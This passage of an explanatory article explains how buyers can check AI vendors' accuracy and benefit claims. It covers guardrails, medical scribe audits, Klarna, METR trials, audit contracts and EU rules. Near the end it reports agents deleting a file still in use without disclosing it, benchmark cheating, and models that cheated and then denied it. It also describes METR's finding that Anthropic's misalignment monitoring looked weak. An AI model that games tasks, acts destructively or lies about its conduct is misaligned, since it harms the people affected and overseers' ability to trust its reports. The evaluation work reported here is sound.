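The same guardrail can behave very differently on two sets of text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.3% for replies in one test set and 56.3% in another. In *PGuard* (2026), several versions of a new guardrail stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic, and two versions of Qwen3Guard stopped more. The Qwen3Guard family flagged none of Waibl and colleagues' 300 harmless prompts. Plain prompts written for a test are clearly easier to classify correctly than real ones, although PGuard's developers were testing a competitor, and the versions and settings may differ between the two studies.

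Test sets can also favour particular models. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, but the team then realised that another Mistral model had written some of them. After they had those requests paraphrased, the small model's score fell to 94%. Scores on fixed test sets also overstate the protection a guardrail gives, because determined attackers adapt to published defences.

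Public sets also don't cover the retailer's products, policies or customers. They are useful for making a shortlist, but the retailer then has to measure the candidates on its own traffic.

### Measuring a guardrail on live traffic

The retailer should begin in shadow mode, but it can learn little about the guardrail's errors from the flag rate alone. Uber's team similarly notes that disagreements between an old policy and a new one show which cases to investigate, but somebody still has to decide which policy was right. At Uber, a stronger model labels production examples without seeing the guardrail's verdict. Reviewers then check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. Pal and colleagues report that the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should block.

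Experts should review random samples of both flagged and passed requests without knowing which sample each request came from. Suppose the strict guardrail flags 5,095 of the million requests, and experts find that 8 of 400 flagged requests are harmful. The guardrail then caught roughly 100 harmful requests, though anything from about 45 to 200 is plausible. The other flags, about 5,000, were wrong, so the false positive rate is about 0.5%, which is a fairly precise estimate.

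Recall is much harder to measure. If the experts read 2,000 passed requests and find nothing harmful, the true rate among passed requests could still be 0.15%, or nearly 1,500 misses. Recall could then be anywhere from about 6% to 100%. The retailer can get a better estimate by reading more of the requests that scored just below the threshold and by following up complaints. It can also run several hundred known harmful messages through the guardrail, which gives a usable recall figure for the kinds of harm those messages cover.

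Once the guardrail starts blocking, customers need an easy way to appeal to a person. Appeals show which rules cause trouble, but they undercount wrong blocks because many customers leave without appealing. If 4% of 5,000 wrongly blocked customers appeal, the retailer hears from 200.

Measuring completed tasks gives a fuller picture of a guardrail's drawbacks. An A/B test can compare the current threshold with a stricter one by measuring the share of all customers whose problems get solved. Where switching the guardrail off would be dangerous, both arms should keep at least the current protection.

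### Why blocks are not harm prevented

A vendor's dashboard might report 5,095 "threats stopped" for the retailer's million requests, even though 5,000 of those came from ordinary customers. The 95 correct blocks can't be counted as 95 harms prevented either, because one person may have sent the same message 20 times, and the main model might have refused anyway.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated a guardrail's refusals from those of the model behind it. The guardrail's share was 0%, 41–45% or 99%, depending on what text it received. The 99% came from a test setup that no real deployment could reproduce. Reporting only total refusals would credit the guardrail with the model's refusals too.

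Many harmful requests would fail even without a guardrail. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave dangerous instructions to a simulated household robot. Without a guardrail, the robot caused the intended hazard in 48% of runs. One guardrail intervened in 60% of runs but reduced the hazard rate by only 28 percentage points, to 20%.

The retailer can estimate how many harmful replies the guardrail prevented from its own assistant. For each correctly flagged request, it can generate the reply the assistant would have given, without sending it or running any tools, and have an expert judge whether that reply would have done harm. If the assistant would have refused 70 of the 95 correctly flagged requests, the guardrail prevented at most 25 harmful replies.

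### Strict or light

The case for strict filtering is that some misses cause irreversible harm. A customer whose harmless question the guardrail blocks can rephrase it or phone the shop, but someone injured by bad advice about a battery can't undo the injury. A miss may also hurt people who never used the product and had no say in its threshold. The deployer rarely knows the guardrail's true recall, so caution about uncounted misses seems reasonable.

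The case against a strict setting is that it wrongly blocks users every day and may prevent little harm if the main model already refuses most bad requests. Wrong blocks also disproportionately affect people with questions about crime, medicine or danger, who may need an answer most. *TWGuard* (2026) reports from field experience that false positives can substantially worsen the user experience and raise maintenance costs. Customers who learn that the assistant refuses ordinary questions may take them to a tool with no guardrail.

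Uber accepted more missed attacks to avoid blocking legitimate requests. In its tests, the guardrail model it deployed let through 15% of a general set of attacks, more than any of the other four candidates, but approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests. The smallest candidate approved only 49% to 67%, which would have made the product nearly useless.

For most companies, using one guardrail setting for everything is probably a mistake. The retailer can be strict about refunds and battery advice and lenient about delivery questions. Where a flag brings in a member of staff instead of ending the conversation, a false alarm does less harm, so the retailer can set a much lower threshold for flagging.

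## Why do vendors' figures differ from independent ones?

Outside testers often report far more errors than vendors do. Some vendors make claims that their evidence can't support, but a large gap can also arise when testers and vendors use different definitions, reviewers, instructions or thresholds to count errors. The Composo researchers who found that LLM judges miss omissions have also measured how much these choices can change the reported error rate.

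### An audit of three AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which a clinician then checks and signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were 57 recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated US appointments and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. The researchers looked for errors in four steps:

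1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times. On 11 passes it looked for one known kind of error, and on the last for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. It dropped the ones it had rated unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript, under instructions to refute it if that was at all defensible.
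4. A third model decided the cases where they disagreed.

After these steps, 618 candidate errors remained, and 177 of the 565 notes contained at least one (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several passes could find the same error, so the researchers estimated that there were about 265 distinct errors.

Some of the errors could do harm. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. When another patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

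The scribes had no patient records, which in a hospital would often supply the name. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Clinicians checked only 33 of the 618 findings. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The researchers also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. The models may have been too strict, or the clinicians, who rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, may tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

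The audit also had no clinician-written notes for comparison. The same team had earlier found a material discrepancy in each of 98 clinician-written notes, but with a different procedure, so the two results don't show whether scribes make more mistakes than people.

Composo sells evaluation tools, and it benefits if buyers stop trusting simple error rates. But it used none of its own products in the audit and released its prompts, verdicts and code. It did not name the scribes, so nobody can compare its figures with those three vendors' own claims.

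### The same notes under two instructions

To measure the effect of their own procedure, Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same, but the new instruction told Claude to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want fixed before the note became official, including minor or debatable points.

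| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Here "lenient" means lenient towards the candidate errors, so it is harsher on the scribes. Changing the instruction raised the share of verified candidates by a factor of 8.5. All 902 changed verdicts went from refuted to verified.

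The share of notes found to contain errors also depended on which model reviewed them. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 made almost no difference, so a vendor's use of a panel of reviewers shouldn't reassure buyers much.

The instruction had its largest effect on errors that are a matter of judgement. Strict reviewers verified 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%. Judging whether a dose is wrong depends much less on the reviewer's attitude.

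The instruction also changed how the products compared. Under the strict instruction, one scribe's share of verified candidates was 4.5 times another's. Under the lenient one, the largest gap was a factor of 1.2, and two of the scribes swapped places in the ranking. This result suggests that buyers can't count on a strict and a lenient reviewer to agree on which product is better.

None of these rates is the true one, because people reasonably disagree about what a note must contain. The lenient result comes from one model reading each candidate once, and another model might verify more or fewer. The experiment also covers only the review of candidates. A less thorough search for errors would lower every figure in the table.

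### Eight sources of difference

The instruction to the reviewer is one part of a counting procedure. This table lists the main ways two honestly reported figures for similar products can differ. Most of the examples come from the scribe audit or studies it cites.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | One vendor's research team found unsupported content in 35.2% of a set of notes, or 9.1% after it accepted reasonable clinical inferences |
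| Denominator | If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, up to about 36% of 30-sentence notes contain one |
| Choice of cases | The three scribes made errors in 43.4% of notes on the UK recordings and 13.5% of notes on ten scenarios that one researcher wrote |
| Reviewer | On another vendor's notes, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% and unaided clinicians in 6.2% |
| Baseline | A rate of 31% for AI notes sounds worse alone than beside 20% for physicians' notes on the same appointments |
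| Time window | Figures from the first month can't include problems that build up over a year |
| Product version | The scribes wrote some of their notes in June 2026 and the rest in August, and none of the products gave a version number |
| Selective publication | If a product is right 90% of the time, its best score in ten tests of 200 cases will be about 93% on average |

The 36% assumes that errors are spread evenly. In practice they cluster, so fewer notes would contain one.

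Several of these differences often occur together. Suppose a scribe writes 1,000 notes of 30 sentences each and makes 400 errors across 300 of the notes, and 20 of those errors are severe. An outside tester who counts notes with any error would report a failure rate of 30%. A vendor that counts severe errors per sentence would report 20 in 30,000, or 0.07%, and could advertise that 99.93% of sentences are free of severe errors. Both failure rates are correct, but the tester's is 450 times the vendor's.

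Matching even one of these choices can bring figures much closer together. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in earlier audits of scribes, but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' audit. One earlier study instead measured the share of notes with an omission and found 18%. By that measure, the new audit's figure is 15.4%. The two studies used different reviewers and products, so the agreement may be partly luck.

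Selective publication is the hardest difference to detect, because readers can't see the results that were left out. It affects outsiders' results too, since a test that finds alarming failures attracts more attention than one that finds none. Vendors' terms of use can also restrict what outsiders publish. The terms for the three scribes prohibit reproducing their notes at length, so other researchers can't check the audit's findings against the original text.

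### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises hospital patients' records for staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were using it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an agreement with the company in a press release that called its metrics "likely inaccurate".

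Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said its rate was accurate. It told Healthcare Dive that it selected summaries at random and had an adversarial AI model compare them with the medical records. If the model flagged a possible severe hallucination, a physician reviewed the summary. The company also pointed out that the industry had no standard way to classify such errors.

The agreement carried no fine. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, Pieces had to disclose what its advertised metrics meant or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces also had to disclose how it calculated them. The duties last for five years, though Pieces can ask to end them after one. The attorney general's announcement gave no corrected rate, so the case doesn't show how often the software was wrong.

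Simple arithmetic does show how much evidence such a claim needs. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below p, n must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Under the rule of three, if a check of n summaries finds no severe errors, the vendor can claim with 95% confidence that the severe error rate is below about 3/n. Supporting the rate that Pieces advertised, 1 in 100,000, therefore requires about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors, or about 474,000 if one error is found. A vendor that has checked 10,000 summaries without finding a severe error can claim only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate that Pieces advertised.

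Reading 300,000 summaries at two minutes each would take a physician 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work. An automated first check like the one Pieces described makes the task feasible, but the physician sees only what the model flags. If the model catches half of the severe errors, the company must check 600,000 summaries to support the same claim. To measure the model's recall, the company also needs enough real severe errors to test it on, and these are difficult to find if they are as rare as it says.

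The definition of a severe error matters just as much. A company that counts an invented allergy as severe only if it changed the patient's treatment will report a much lower rate of severe errors than one that counts every invented allergy as severe.

### Accuracy on which texts?

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that predicted whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, the company had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They had measured the 98.3% accuracy on academic text.

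Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other ordinary prose. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best overall accuracy was 74.5% and the model detected 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The published figure was therefore correct for academic text but misleading for Workado's customers.

The FTC then confused two measures in its press release, which says that the tool's "accuracy rate" on general content was 53% and that it "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the model's recall, not its accuracy. If both figures come from a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model also classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, whereas a coin toss would get only half of them right. Recall is still the figure that matters to a customer who wanted to know whether a detector would catch her AI-written copy, as the complaint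 argues.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the FTC's final order to 28 August 2025. Workado may no longer make claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025).

Newer detectors are better, but their error rates still depend on the texts. The vendors Pangram and GPTZero claim their detectors wrongly flag less than 1% of human writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested both on research abstracts. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before anyone could have used a modern language model. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the result supports the vendors' claim but doesn't quite prove it.

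Pangram flagged 14.9% of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. These flags may not be mistakes, since some of the researchers probably did use AI. Pangram also flagged a much higher share of theology abstracts (26.6%) than chemistry abstracts (2.1%). Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or the detector may be worse at judging their prose, but it's impossible to tell without knowing which abstracts were written with AI.

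Karr and colleagues also had a language model polish the older abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64% of the results. That figure is the detector's recall if a polished abstract counts as AI writing, but its false positive rate if the abstract still counts as the researcher's own work. A university and a vendor could therefore cite the same experiment for opposite conclusions.

### Klarna's first month

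Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page that promotes the project, lists results from the first month:

- The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats.
- It did the work of 700 full-time agents.
- Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.
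- Repeat inquiries fell by 25%.
- Customers solved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.

The last comparison needs a better baseline. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant in 2024, found that it recited documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. If the assistant mostly handles easy questions, its times should be compared with the times people took on easy questions. Suppose staff used to spend 5 minutes on each of the easiest two-thirds of cases and 23 minutes on each of the rest, an average of 11. An assistant that takes 2 minutes then saves 3 minutes on an easy question instead of 9.

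The figure of 700 agents is also hard to interpret. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours, which is a month's work for roughly 2,600 people who handle one chat at a time. The figure could still be right if agents handle several chats at once, or if much of the 11 minutes was waiting. But OpenAI's page doesn't explain the calculation, so a retailer can't use the figure to estimate its own savings.

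In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". The company began recruiting human agents so that customers could always reach a person. Ivanova reports that the new scheme had two agents at that point, and Klarna told her that it was "very much still AI-first", so the many headlines that treated the change as the failure of the project went too far.

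Klarna did not withdraw its earlier figures. A spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% since the launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. The 82% matches the first-month drop from 11 minutes to 2, so the company may have been repeating its first-month results more than a year later. By November 2025 it was claiming that its AI assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025).

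The first-month figures and the later remark about quality can both be true. Satisfaction scores and repeat inquiries can miss customers who give up, and some problems with a service appear only after customers have needed it several times. Siemiatkowski gave no measurement, so we can't tell from his remark how much quality fell, or for whom.

### What vendors can measure better

Vendors often have better data than their critics. They can sample real traffic, check outputs against full records and test the current version. They may also be the only ones with enough data to test claims about very rare errors. Even if Fox and colleagues had found no errors in their 565 notes, they could have claimed only that fewer than about 0.5% of notes contained one, based on the rule of three.

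Some vendors also publish unflattering results. The comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes came from the company that made the AI. The vendor whose notes had an error rate of 6.2% according to clinicians also published the 24.4% rate from its automated reviewer. Still, Fox and colleagues found that none of the vendor evaluations they cite came with a full published procedure, so outsiders can't repeat them.

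Independent tests can be unfair to a product. Vendors update AI scribes often, and 121 of the notes in the audit were about six weeks older than the rest. The scribes also worked without the patient records that many hospitals would give them. One scribe received transcripts and the other two replayed audio, which is one reason the researchers refuse to rank them.

An artificial setting can also make a product look better than it is. Fox and colleagues note that real consultations are longer and messier than those in their recordings, and a scribe that works well with an actor who speaks clearly may do worse with a frightened patient in a noisy room. Without a test on real consultations, it isn't clear whether the audit's rate is too high or too low for a working clinic.

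## How can a buyer or an outside body check a vendor's claim?

Buyers can test a product on their own cases and find out what happened to the customers afterwards, which outside researchers usually can't do. They should start testing before they sign anything, because the demonstrations vendors like to offer as proof are weak evidence, even when they go well.

Ahuja assessed 72 combinations of task, model and prompt design against two standards. Fifty-seven passed the demonstration standard, which required getting every part of one case right once. To pass the production standard, a combination had to be at least 99% accurate over all cases and repeats, give the same answer each time, quote passages that exist, and state lower confidence when it was wrong. Of the 57, 32 passed, and three of the others failed only because their answers changed between runs. These are one practitioner's standards,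 so another firm's numbers would differ. One model got 92.7% of items right overall but 31.9% on reconciling a balance with a list of transactions, so a buyer should test the exact task it needs.

To compare products, the retailer could run 200 old customer messages through each one three times, remove anything in the replies that identifies the product, shuffle them and have staff grade them.

### Checking a reported rate

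Once the product is live, the buyer can check the vendor's figures in seven steps:

1. Restate the claim as a measurable quantity. "Resolves 67% of cases" might become "the assistant solved the customer's original problem within seven days, without staff, in 67% of all conversations in September".
2. Obtain the counting procedure and the product version, since a change of instructions to the reviewer can multiply an error rate. If the product has no version number, record the dates, as Fox and colleagues had to do with the three scribes.
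3. Draw a random sample from the complete list of the buyer's own cases. The vendor shouldn't choose the sample or remove cases from the list first.
4. Hide the product's identity from the reviewers, and also hide how the vendor counted each case.
5. Write down the sample size, the exclusions and the rule for a pass before anyone reads a case.
6. Report an interval with the result.
7. Repeat the check after each major update.

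Suppose a vendor reports that its assistant resolved 6,700 (67%) of the retailer's 10,000 conversations in September. The retailer picks 400 of the resolved conversations at random. Staff read each trace, check the payment ledger, look for later calls and emails, and phone the customer if the outcome is still unclear. They find that 60 of the 400 customers (15%) still had their problem.

corrected rate = 67% × (1 − 0.15) ≈ 57%

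The margin of error on the 15% is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying that by 0.67 gives 2.3 points, so the 95% interval for the corrected rate is roughly 55% to 59%. If the vendor charges $0.99 per resolution, the retailer pays about $1.16 for each problem actually solved.

This audit can only lower the vendor's figure, because staff read only conversations the vendor had counted as resolved. The assistant may also have solved some of the other 3,300, for example when a customer got an answer and then ignored a follow-up question. If staff check 200 of the 3,300 and find 20 solved, the estimate rises by 3.3 points (33% × 10%) to about 60%, with an interval of 58% to 63%.

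If the contract promises a rate of at least 60%, the one-sided audit shows a breach and the fuller one doesn't. The retailer therefore has to choose the design before it has any results, and the fuller design is the fair choice.

Missing answers can matter more than sampling error. If staff find 60 unsolved cases but can't determine the outcome of another 40, the corrected rate could be between 50% and 57%, even before accounting for sampling error. More phone calls to settle the unknown cases will narrow that range, but a larger sample won't.

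Comparing versions takes a larger audit. The retailer would need about 900 cases from before an update and 900 from after it to have a good chance of noticing a rise in the unsolved share from 15% to 20%.

### Why a correct rate doesn't give the benefit

Even if the 57% figure is accurate, staff would have solved many of the same problems. The retailer still needs a holdout group, served the old way, to measure what it gained.

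Suppose a buyer sends a random 1,000 of its 10,000 customers straight to staff, who solve 88% of their problems. Among the other 9,000, the assistant solves 57% of problems and passes 33% of customers to staff, who solve 90% of those cases. Together they solve about 87% of problems. The difference of about one point between the groups has a margin of error of about two points, so the assistant may have slightly lowered the share of problems solved, slightly raised it or left it unchanged.

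The benefit in this example is lower cost. A conversation costs $1 if the assistant handles it alone and $8 if it reaches staff, so the average cost per customer falls from $8 to $3.31. That may be an excellent reason to buy the product. But a manager who read "67% resolved" might have expected far more customers to leave with their problem solved, and the holdout shows no sign of that.

The retailer should write the holdout into the contract, because a vendor that charges per resolution loses revenue on every customer in the holdout, and a minimum-volume clause can make a holdout expensive. The retailer should also run the holdout before it dismisses the staff who used to answer these customers, because without them it can't compare the vendor's system with the old service.

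### Why impressions can't replace measurement

An experiment with programmers gives good reason to doubt users' reports that a product saves them time, so a holdout is useful even when every user reports a saving.

*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes a randomised trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI was speeding them up.

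That result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The ten took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster. *METR's developer productivity research* warns against quoting the follow-up as proof of an 18% gain.

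The second experiment ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

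An experiment can miss most of a real gain if developers hold back tasks. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts 30 of them to two hours each and the other 70 to nine and a half, saving 27.5% of the total time. If the developer never submits those 30 tasks, the experiment will measure a saving of 5%. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound.

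The same thing could happen to a company that postpones its holdout for a year, because staff who depend on a tool will resist giving it up and may find ways around the rule.

Self-reports are hard to interpret, though they are easy to collect. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they knew that earlier trials had found a gap between what people believed and what was measured. The trials don't refute the survey, because they covered different people and tools. A claim that the assistant saves staff an hour a day gives the retailer a reason to time their work.

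### What each level of access can establish

How much an outsider can check depends on what the vendor lets it examine.

| Access | What a checker can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | How models compare on the same tasks | How the buyer's application behaves with its own prompts, tools and customers |
| The product | Error rates on cases the checker supplies | Error rates on live traffic |
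| Complete logs | How often the application failed in real use, and for which customers | What happened after the conversation, and what the vendor tested but left out |
| Confidential evidence | Whether internal results and incidents support the public claim | Whether the checker's own judgement is sound, since readers can't examine the evidence |

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public test that opened on 1 December 2026, has 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

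A gap that large is very unlikely to come from the choice of scenarios. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because the 25 scenarios share 11 environments, and repeating each variant five times adds no new kinds of task. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this means outsiders can't check whether the items are fair. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but it is a startup that sells AI security products, so it gains when buyers worry about unsafe agents. Its changelog also lists results for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so it apparently grades at least one system it helped develop.

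Other testers can get quite different results with other tasks. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. Most of them denied it when asked, so asking an agent about its conduct cannot replace reading its logs.

If the retailer has access to the product, it can write its own version of such a test. It could instruct the assistant to close complaints quickly, give it 50 complaints it can't solve, and count how many it marks as solved. If the retailer has logs, it can look for the same behaviour in conversations with real customers, including situations nobody thought to test.

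### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Confidential evidence can change a checker's conclusion, as METR's work on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows. The report argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which AI models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do. They had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that someone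 with only the public version could not have reached.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked from the written report alone, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent but not whether its account of its systems was true. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks.

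METR has since gained much closer access to Anthropic. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports in Japanese on the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Kanehiro also reports that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

Anthropic kept a right to redact, and in November it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them rested on redacted material. Closer access gave METR better evidence, but the public could examine less of it.

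Private access can also reveal that a true statement is unhelpful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the July models had already passed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

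Few retailers could get this kind of access. But a large buyer could ask to read a vendor's records of incidents and failed tests under a confidentiality agreement, and could insist on the right to say publicly whether those records support the advertised figures.

### Who pays the auditor

Readers who can't examine the evidence have to rely on the auditor. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. The essay, written before METR's reviews came out, makes three main objections: METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies, which METR discloses; it has too few people; and Anthropic can end its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

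The objection about authority seems right, but the one about independence is harder to judge. METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, which is some evidence that its ties to the company don't control it, but outsiders can't tell whether METR would have been harsher without those ties.

An evaluator's funding can raise similar doubts even when no developer pays for the evaluation. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. It refuses money that would give a funder control over what it publishes. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish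 a conflict-of-interest policy. Disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, but lets readers take it into account when they judge an evaluation.

In a commercial audit, the vendor alone shouldn't choose and pay the auditor, because an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The buyer isn't neutral either, since its staff have a reason to find unsolved cases if it gets a refund for each one. A reasonable arrangement is for both sides to agree on an auditor and pay a fixed fee in advance. The vendor may correct facts and protect trade secrets, and the auditor may state what the vendor removed.

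### What to put in the contract

A buyer has little leverage after it signs, so it should ask for these terms first:

- Audit: the buyer or its auditor may sample any case, use its own definition of success and share the result with other buyers.
- Log export: the buyer can download complete traces in a usable format, including conversations that the vendor left out of its rate.
- Notice of changes: the vendor announces changes to the model, the prompt or the counting rule at least 14 days ahead, and records the version on every trace. Otherwise the buyer may learn of a change only from its customers.
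- Overlap: the old version stays available for 30 days, so that the buyer can run the same cases on both.
- Holdout: the buyer may send up to 10% of customers elsewhere without a penalty.
- Remedy: if an audit finds that the vendor overcounted, the vendor refunds the difference.

The vendor can fairly ask for limits in return, such as a cap on the number of audits a year and protection for other customers' data.

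An audit has to be worth its cost. If checking a case takes six minutes, 400 cases take 40 hours, or $1,600 at $40 an hour. In the example, 15% of 6,700 monthly charges at $0.99 each is about $1,000. A monthly audit would therefore cost more than it recovered, while a quarterly one would recover nearly twice its cost. A small shop with 500 conversations a month can't justify this. It could share one audit with other customers of the same vendor, but the result would be an average that might not fit any of them.

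### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make logs and monitoring compulsory for some applications. Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or grade students. The vendor is usually the "provider" under the Act.

- Logging: under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
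- Monitoring by the deployer: Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and watch how it performs. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.
- Post-market monitoring: under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

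These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. Post-market monitoring in practice starts on the same dates, because it covers only high-risk systems. Most systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after it.

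Since 2 August 2026, there has been a duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This duty covers the retailer's assistant. The logging and monitoring duties almost certainly won't, even after 2027, because answering questions about headsets and refunds isn't a high-risk use. If the retailer wants six months of logs from its vendor, it will have to write that into the contract.
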